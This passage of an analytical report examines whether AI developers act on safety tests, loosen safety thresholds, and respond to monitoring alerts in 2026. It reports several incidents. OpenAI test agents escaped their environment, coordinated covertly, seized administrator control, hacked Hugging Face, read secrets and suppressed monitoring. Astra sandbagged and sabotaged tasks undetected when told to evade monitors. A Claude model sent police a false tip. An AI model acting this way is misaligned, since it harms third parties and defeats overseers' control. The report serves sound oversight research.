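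The earlier tests of Sonnet 3.7 seem to have mattered more. That model was well below the threshold, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected the next models to come close to it. A test result can therefore change the safeguards on a later model without affecting the model tested. A study that matched each result only with the release that followed would miss this effect.

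The tests of Opus 4 could still have changed what Anthropic did by showing that the model needed even stricter safeguards, but Anthropic ruled out the need for them. Anthropic also said that it might remove or adjust the new protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

### Fewer users for Claude Mythos

Before allowing widespread internal use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour, a step it had never taken before. It added the check because early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24.

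Further tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Both attackers and defenders could have used this ability. On April 7 Anthropic published the system card and announced that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners that received access for defensive work, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

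Anthropic attributes this decision directly to the test results but does not name the people who made it. In a footnote, the company adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The assessment under that policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The hacking results therefore changed the release through the company's judgment, not its formal thresholds. A company can abandon a voluntary restriction like this more easily than one its policy requires.

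The public waited about two months for a model of this class. On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had made broader access conditional on building sufficient safeguards.

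Publicity alone seems an unlikely explanation for the restricted launch, although such a launch can also benefit a company by advertising the model's power to large customers. Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model for a time and committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project.

### A delay for Astra

The clearest case of delay is OpenAI's Astra in August 2026, but two possible causes came close together. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face during a test. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from its evaluation of Astra that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

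OpenAI's own accounts link these events to different pauses:

| When | What OpenAI held back | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
| For two weeks after the incident | Some training of its latest models, including Astra | Mainly the incident |
| From August 7 | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | The evaluation |
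| Until August 28 | A large training run for future versions of Astra | Both |

The cause of the two-week pause is the hardest to identify. On August 18, OpenAI cited both the incident and the evaluation as reasons for tighter safeguards, then described the pause. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, links the pause only to the incident. The pause that began on August 7 is easier to explain, because OpenAI announced it the day after reaching its conclusion about Astra, and the framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

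The evaluation therefore caused a separate pause, but the incident may have made OpenAI more willing to act on the result. By August 7, the company had been tightening security for weeks and had already seen the dangers of a model that could break into other systems. It is unclear from these accounts how strictly OpenAI would have applied its framework without the break-in.

Later tests confirmed the concern. Astra solved every problem in a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. In work led by experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive this rating. It released the model two days later, 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule the rating out.

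By then OpenAI had changed the safeguards and the planned access. In its tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. The company also monitored the model whenever customers used it with tools, and initially offered advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers. The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI had not published a release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

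OpenAI released its model Astra despite bad safety results, which it disclosed the same day. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

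OpenAI had arguments for releasing the model. The model evaded monitors when instructed to in tests, and it was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security rules. But the monitors were one of the safeguards for the release, so the evasion weakened part of the case for it. OpenAI said it would continue to investigate.

Delays like Astra's seem rare. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests Astra's may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Competitors did not necessarily follow. Days before OpenAI announced its wider pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

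### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders rarely learn about models that a company never releases. Fortune (2026) reports that a second OpenAI model, unreleased and unnamed, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. The public knows about this model only because of the attack. A developer could abandon a model after a bad evaluation without telling anyone, so the public record may omit the strongest possible response to an evaluation.

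Fixes that developers don't publicize are probably much more common. Anthropic says that its specialists shared problems with the team training Claude 4 during development, and that the team was able to improve later versions, but it does not list the problems or the changes. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outside testers mostly assess models after developers have added safeguards, and recommended reporting results from before and after. A large difference between the two would show that developers had reduced a danger, but not which test had prompted them to do so.

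These gaps make developers look less responsive than they are, but others make them look more responsive. Some agreements with outside assessors contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the assessors' findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the public may then learn only that a review took place. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information for a report that METR could publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

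Companies also have more reason to publicize a cautious decision than a result they disregarded. Almost everything known about Opus 4, Mythos and Astra comes from the companies that released them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably check developers' safety claims. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is more convincing because the company admitted something against its own interest, but it did so after users had already seen the fault.

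Recognizing a result that only confirmed an existing decision is even harder. Anthropic happened to publish the date when it chose stricter safeguards for Opus 4. Without that date, the release would look like a direct response to the tests. Anthropic may also have decided to restrict Mythos before the hacking results came in, since it had expected a powerful model from early in training, but nothing public shows that it had already planned a limited release.

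### How far the prediction holds

The prediction fails at Anthropic and OpenAI for the most serious dangers. Tests of models' biological and hacking skills contributed to stricter safeguards for Opus 4, a restricted release for Mythos Preview, and changes to Astra's safeguards, who could use it, and when it was released. A company that ran evaluations only for show would not have made these changes.

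The prediction may still be right for less dramatic results. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease and Astra despite the weakness in its monitoring, and xAI released a model that exceeded a published limit. The Belfer Center study found few documented responses even to significant risks. This evidence can't reliably show how often developers act on evaluation results, because the release decisions are prominent cases and the study could not count fixes developers made without publicizing them.

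The evidence better supports a narrower version of the prediction, that evaluation results are more likely to change the conditions of a release than to prevent it. Opus 4 and Astra were released to the public, as was a model of Mythos's class after Anthropic added safeguards. If the safeguards work, releasing these models was a reasonable response to the results.

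## What happens to safety thresholds when models approach them?

An evaluation result can trigger a safeguard only if the threshold is still in place when the result arrives. Developers set their own thresholds and can change them. The second prediction was that developers would loosen thresholds as their models approached them.

### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic's central promise, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated, was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

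All three companies have since loosened parts of their frameworks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the company's revisions, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares two versions of Google's framework. The table lists five important changes.

| Revision | Before | After | Company's reason | How near its models were |
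|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model able to copy and adapt itself without help needs stricter safeguards | Such a model needs more tests, and Anthropic speeds up work on the safeguards | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify the safeguards | No model had reached a threshold for stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards do not depend on rivals | OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival's release can change how much risk OpenAI's own model adds | OpenAI thought its models were on the verge of helping novices create known biological threats |
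| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security must withstand all insiders except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | Security need not withstand sophisticated insiders, or any compromised by a state | The main danger was many users getting past the filters, not theft by a few employees | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under these safeguards the same month |
| Google, September 2025 | The threshold for biological and similar weapons names specific kinds of help, such as with dual-use scientific protocols | The threshold refers to help in "reference scenarios" | No clear reason | Google said in 2025 that its strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities |
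| Anthropic, February 2026 | No dangerous model without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | If one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace | Models passed most quick biology tests, and one threshold for AI research was becoming hard to rule out |

The companies also tightened parts of their policies. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and Google's 2025 revision added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers.

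OpenAI's clause lets it weaken the safeguards for models that cross a threshold if a rival is careless, but it leaves the thresholds unchanged. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as everyday AI tools improve. Even with the safeguards clause in place, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in 2026 and delayed its release.

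Google made several other requirements less definite. One threshold had covered AI that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". Google had also said it would update its safety arguments after further testing, and now says it may. It can now justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

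The timing is most suspicious at xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI released Grok 4 in July with hacking test results that exceeded those thresholds, then published a final framework without them in August. Companies change drafts for many reasons, but xAI gave outsiders no clear explanation for this change.

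### Two outside reviews

The most widely reported criticism of these changes came in July from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public evidence up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. No company received an overall grade above C+.

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached a red line. Only five of the nine companies it assessed had published a safety framework, those four and xAI. The institute didn't count how many commitments each company kept, strengthened or weakened, so we can't tell from its figure whether the frameworks became weaker overall. The institute also has its own position on superintelligence, and one of its indicators is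 whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) summarized the review by saying the companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. That fairly describes Google's rewording, but not Anthropic's rewrite, which the company announced and defended at length.

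Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, had examined the documents in more detail in December 2025. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, 0% means the framework does not mention the point, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will".

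Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. The scores cover only what companies have written. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. It scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

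One criterion is whether anyone has the job of challenging management's decisions about risk. This matters for thresholds because executives who can overrule every objection to a release can probably also overrule objections to a looser threshold. OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia scored highest, with 50% each. OpenAI earned its score for the Safety Advisory Group, but lost marks because its leaders can decide without the group. Anthropic scored 25% because it asked for criticism of its assessments but had no standing body to provide it. Meta also scored 25%, and the other seven companies scored 10% or less. Google named three internal councils in the earlier version of its framework, but replaced them in 2025 with an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

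### Correction or retreat?

A company may loosen a threshold because complying with it is about to become expensive. One would expect this if the company had adopted the threshold mainly to impress outsiders. But a company may also loosen a threshold because the first version was crude and the company has learned more since.

Anthropic's first policy was crude in places. It required a full round of evaluations every three months, and Anthropic found that this left too little time for thorough tests. It also required a safety margin that nobody knew how to measure. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished one round three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

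The timing of a change cannot separate the two explanations by itself. A company learns most about a threshold when a model comes near it, so honest corrections should also cluster there. Three questions can help:

- Did the company announce the change before it knew the results that the old wording would have acted on?
- Did it tighten other requirements at the same time, including what it must do and not just what it must publish?
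- Did anyone outside the company review the change before it took effect?

None of these three tests is conclusive. For example, a company that expects a bad result can loosen the threshold in advance, and an outside reviewer can be too friendly. But a revision that fails all three is hard to defend as a correction.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest levels of its policy might require safeguards that no company could provide alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, described its own strongest security standard as "currently not possible". Biology was one example of the ambiguity. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low,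 but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the end.

Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to correct a policy. The other two reasons are, in effect, that the old promise would become too burdensome to keep while competitors carried on. Neither involves faulty wording or new evidence that the models are safer.

Anthropic said that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels, but it already had warning signs. On February 10, it said it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The new policy took effect on February 24, the same day that staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, since such a large rewrite must have taken some time, but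 the dates mean that Anthropic loosened the policy knowing that a much stronger model was coming.

Anthropic also tightened some requirements. It now has to publish regular Risk Reports, and in some circumstances outside experts must review them. It must keep the protections it introduced with Opus 4, or better ones, whatever its rivals do. In return it gave up much of its promise to stop. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

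- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic must then match them.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation. The previous version of its policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without them, so the change was less abrupt than it seems.

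Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so no independent outsider had to approve the rewrite. But outsiders could respond to the company's published reasons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about constraints was better than promises the company would not keep, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

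The threshold for AI research is a better candidate for a correction. Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4, which it could barely rule out, with the much higher level that defines a highly capable model. It then revised the definition twice, each time resolving an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach. In April 2026 it specified that AI must double the pace of progress, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI tools would not cross the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. Anthropic says it always meant to detect a dramatic acceleration but has found this difficult to define.

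These changes are less like JPMorgan's switch to a more permissive risk model than they appear on their own, because Anthropic still does the main thing AI R&D-4 required. That duty was to identify the risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic began publishing such reports without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, and the Risk Reports now cover the same subject. When a threshold is too vague to apply, doing what it requires anyway is a reasonable solution. The higher threshold still matters because it determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises to delay begin to apply.

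### Google's revision of September 2025

Google does worse on all three questions. It was probably close to its biological weapons threshold when it reworded that threshold, and it did not explain which results had prompted the change. It extended the framework to manipulation and did more on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. But it described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and set no criteria for how much of this risk it would accept. Its other changes mostly made firm duties optional. The framework provides for internal bodies to review updates, but Future of Life Institute reviewers found no mechanism for an internal or external audit.

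Google's changes look more like a retreat than a correction, though they could also be clumsy editing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company may simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Google could have made the changes easier to judge by publishing a list of them with reasons, as Anthropic does.

### Which thresholds held

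The companies kept some thresholds even when models reached them. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI applied its highest rating to Astra. Each company could add safeguards and still release its model. Anthropic says the safeguards it introduced with Opus 4 came at a reasonable cost. Companies mostly weakened promises that might have required them to stop while their rivals continued.

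The prediction is therefore right about pledges to pause but too pessimistic about thresholds that call for affordable safeguards. It also doesn't account for how openly Anthropic acted. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to keep a ceremonial rule on paper and ignore it, but a company planning to do that would have had little need to rewrite its policy in public and accept the criticism.

There is little evidence that developers loosen safety thresholds because their models are close to them. Anthropic relaxed its threshold for self-copying models in October 2024, before any of its models had reached a level that required stricter safeguards, but this is only one case. Since early 2025 the leading developers have nearly always had a model close to some threshold, so there are few periods without one to compare with the later revisions.

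## Do monitoring alerts lead to action?

A company can take weeks to decide what an evaluation means for a release, but an alert about a model already running may need a response within minutes. The third prediction was that staff would investigate such alerts but rarely stop the work. The sixth was that correction would come from outside, after a visible failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline of the incident, which makes it possible to test both predictions.

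### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests before the break-in. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | The work continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that stopping the run was not required |
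| July 5 | A second alert followed the failure of a shared internal service | Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and closed the gaps they had found |
| July 7 | None | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | None | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A third alert concerned unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the evaluation the same day |

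Staff responded more strongly as the damage grew. They let the work continue after the first alert, interrupted it for about two days after the second, and shut the evaluation down after the third, six days after the break-in had ended. Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. On July 17 OpenAI, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was affected.

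Even after the third alert, at 12:03 UTC, staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. All three alerts came on a weekend, which may have made it harder to reach senior people.

In the June 27 response, staff investigated, understood roughly what was happening and let it continue, as the third prediction describes. The July 5 response fits the prediction less well, because OpenAI interrupted the tests and made real repairs.

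### Where the chain broke

The on-call staff had no agreed scale for rating the severity of what they saw. The evaluation measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, so some suspicious activity was expected. When agents passed notes and probed the internal network, staff had to judge whether this was a security incident, a safety problem or just persistent work on the assigned task. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident.

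Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, and the on-call staff saw them again in June. Yet when the company repaired the service and restarted the tests in early July, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. Without that history, they could have mistaken the July 5 alert for a flaw in one piece of software, when it was the latest step in something that had been growing for weeks.

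It was probably unclear who could stop the work, given that OpenAI later promised to clarify who decides to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Staff also lacked a quick way to stop it. The company is still developing tools that can find and halt every evaluation of a given type.

The last gap was in coverage. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly on employees' use of coding agents and not on research runs. The alerts in June and July came from ordinary security tools, which detect odd network traffic but not what an agent is trying to do. A reasoning monitor might have revealed that, because the models wrote quite openly about their attempts to deceive the software that graded them. Research runs also needed monitoring more than ordinary use did, because OpenAI had switched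 off some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that the test would measure the models' full ability.

### California's case, and the problem of hindsight

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It blames a culture that put growth and fast development before safety, and alleges that the company broke its internal policies. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the state's unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

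OpenAI's own account agrees with much of this chronology. The company concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But a fault isn't excusable just because several companies share it.

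According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI's own alert on July 19 started the investigation, and OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection on July 20. In both accounts, Hugging Face had announced the attack first.

Staff who ignored warning signs they understood would be an example of decoupling, with the monitoring there for show. But if they missed the signs because they didn't understand them, they may have made an ordinary mistake that looks obvious only because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once one knows how it turned out.

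Hindsight bias is a serious concern in judging June 27. The on-call staff didn't know which alert would matter, as anyone reading the timeline does now, and outsiders don't know how many similar alerts came to nothing. Still, stopping one evaluation for a day or two does little harm. If an escape is 100 times as bad as a pause (an invented ratio), pausing is the better choice whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing an escape. Staff who knew that agents were using a software service to contact one another and move around the network could reasonably have put the chance higher than that.

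It explains much less about July 7. By then staff had direct evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of a service nobody had asked them to attack. Staff blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the public internet the next day. A careful person using only the information available on July 7 might well have asked what else the agents would try.

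None of this shows that the monitoring was merely ceremonial. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own rules, which would be policy–practice decoupling. But the company is only now writing triggers for behaviour of this kind, so staff may have had no specific rule to break. They did roughly what on-call staff normally do, and they reported the software flaw to its maker within about a day. They followed a procedure that failed to protect anyone, which is closer to means–ends decoupling, or to the unplanned muddle that Crilly, Zollo and Hansen found at some multinational companies. No public evidence shows an OpenAI executive overruling anyone who wanted to stop the tests, though internal documents like those from JPMorgan could still emerge in court.

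A count of other incidents would be better evidence than one timeline. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. Some of the others may have been trivial. The third prediction is right about OpenAI if it usually carried on after these incidents, but wrong if it stopped the work after most of them, which would make the summer's decisions exceptions. California accuses OpenAI of withholding the details that would show which it did.

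### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first shut down the models involved, along with the wider pause in model work that also delayed Astra. It then changed how it handles alerts:

- Monitors that read models' reasoning now cover training and evaluations of its most advanced models. The goal is to cover all work in which a model can use tools.
- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after it detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page them at any hour.
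- The staff it pages can end the experiment themselves.
- A new protocol will name the behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. It will also settle which teams take part and who decides.
- OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that it is devoting significantly more of it to monitoring, partly because of the incident and partly because of what Astra can do.

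The new rule requires staff to pause unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But staff connected that alert to the evaluation only later, so they would not have known to pause it. Halting everything that might have been responsible would have worked, but would have been much more disruptive.

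The new rule's effect also depends on what counts as a false alarm. On June 27 the alert was accurate, and staff correctly attributed it to a hacking test. The rule would have required a pause if an alarm is false only when nothing happened. But if staff may also dismiss an alarm because they know which test caused it, they could make the same decision again. A written list of behaviours that always require escalation would prevent that, provided it covers whatever agents do next.

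OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is a weak test, because the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. The June 27 alert had also reached staff two weeks before the break-in, so an extra page would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the work.

Monitors can also fail. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October, more than a month after the technical report, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

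### The arithmetic of false alarms

Wider monitoring also produces more alerts, most of which may be false. For illustration, suppose that a developer runs its models 100,000 times a day and that 10 of these runs are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

Staff receive about 509 alerts a day, of which only 9, or fewer than 2%, are real. If they have time to check 50 at random, they can expect to find 50 × 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 0.9 harmful runs a day, and on roughly 39% of days they will find none. Even with a monitor that sounds excellent, staff find only about one harmful run in ten, and they learn to expect false alarms, as hospital doctors do with drug warnings.

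Checking every alert would solve this, but at ten minutes each it would take 85 hours a day, or about eleven people working full time. The next table, again with invented numbers, compares some ways of improving the monitor instead.

| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Harmful runs found in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Catches all 10 harmful runs | 10 | 500 | 1.0 |
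| Flags 0.05% of harmless runs | 9 | 50 | 7.6 |
| Adds an automated second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 8.1 | 25 | 8.1 |

Catching every harmful run barely helps, because staff still have to find the real alerts among 500 false ones. The second check discards about one real alert a day, but it lets staff find nine times as many harmful runs. The example assumes that staff choose alerts at random. In practice they would start with the ones that look most serious, which helps if the monitor ranks alerts well.

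*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind, run on about 481 million past transcripts to find cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Many runs use the internet legitimately, so the 9.2 million flags were not false alarms in the usual sense, but a person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need more than 70 working years to review them all.

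Developers therefore have little choice but to let AI systems do most of the reviewing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models through prompts. However, a reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the model it monitors.

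Another option is to stop the task before a human reviews the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. In the illustrative example, ending all 509 flagged runs would lose only about 0.5% of the day's work.

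Ending single runs would not always be enough. OpenAI's agents left messages and stolen credentials where later agents could find them, so the danger remained after the original run ended. Pausing the whole evaluation deals with this, but no developer would do that 500 times a day. A rule like OpenAI's can work only if few alerts count as severe, which gives the company a reason to define "severe" narrowly.

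### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes much milder incidents. During tests and internal work, Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

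In the best-known case, a July 18 test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and the model submitted an invented sighting. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

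Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small news site. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police said they knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. They called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says they criticized the company for taking two months to report the tip.

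If Novaknown's date is right, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and 9 more to report it. OpenAI took 8 days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to detect suspicious activity, and one more to tell Hugging Face. Most of Anthropic's delay therefore came before detection, so a stricter duty to report would have shortened it only slightly.

A monitor for escapes would probably have missed the tip, even if it had been running in July. The test gave the model internet access on purpose, and filling in a form looks like ordinary work. To catch it, a monitor would have to recognize that this form went to detectives investigating a real death. OpenAI's staff misjudged the alerts they had, but there seems to have been no alert at Anthropic.

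Anthropic's response is the best evidence against the third prediction. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This stopped a whole class of tests over incidents the company considered minor. OpenAI, by contrast, had restarted its hacking tests on July 7 after fixing the flaws it knew about, without first making sure that it would notice if agents found others. Anthropic's suspension also has a drawback for safety, because tests without the live internet are less like the conditions in which customers use the models.

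### Who prompted the corrections?

The sixth prediction fits OpenAI fairly well. The company expanded its monitoring of research runs only after a break-in that the victim had already made public. Its own alert on July 19 led to the discovery, but Hugging Face's records helped confirm the connection. OpenAI also says that many of the methods it now uses to train and test models for misconduct were in development well before the incident. If so, the failure sped up some corrections already under way inside the company.

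Outsiders influenced Anthropic less directly. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported its first three break-ins on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. The timing suggests that OpenAI's failure prompted the search. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review, before METR had read anything.

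The police tip is a partial exception. Anthropic found the tip, reported it and suspended the tests before anyone outside the company had noticed it. Regulators and reporters were already looking for such cases that year, so this doesn't show how the company would behave without that scrutiny. But it suggests that a developer can correct itself after another company's visible failure, before having one of its own. The pharmaceutical company's managers had no such warning, because other companies' forecasting failures did not make the news.

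## Do the safety tests measure the risks they are meant to measure?

A developer can run every test its safety framework calls for, act on the results, and still misjudge the danger if the tests measure something else. The fourth prediction was this kind of means–ends decoupling, in which staff carry out tests faithfully but learn little about the risk. The safety paperwork for a British military aircraft is an extreme precedent.

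### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up with independent advice from the company QinetiQ, according to the official inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

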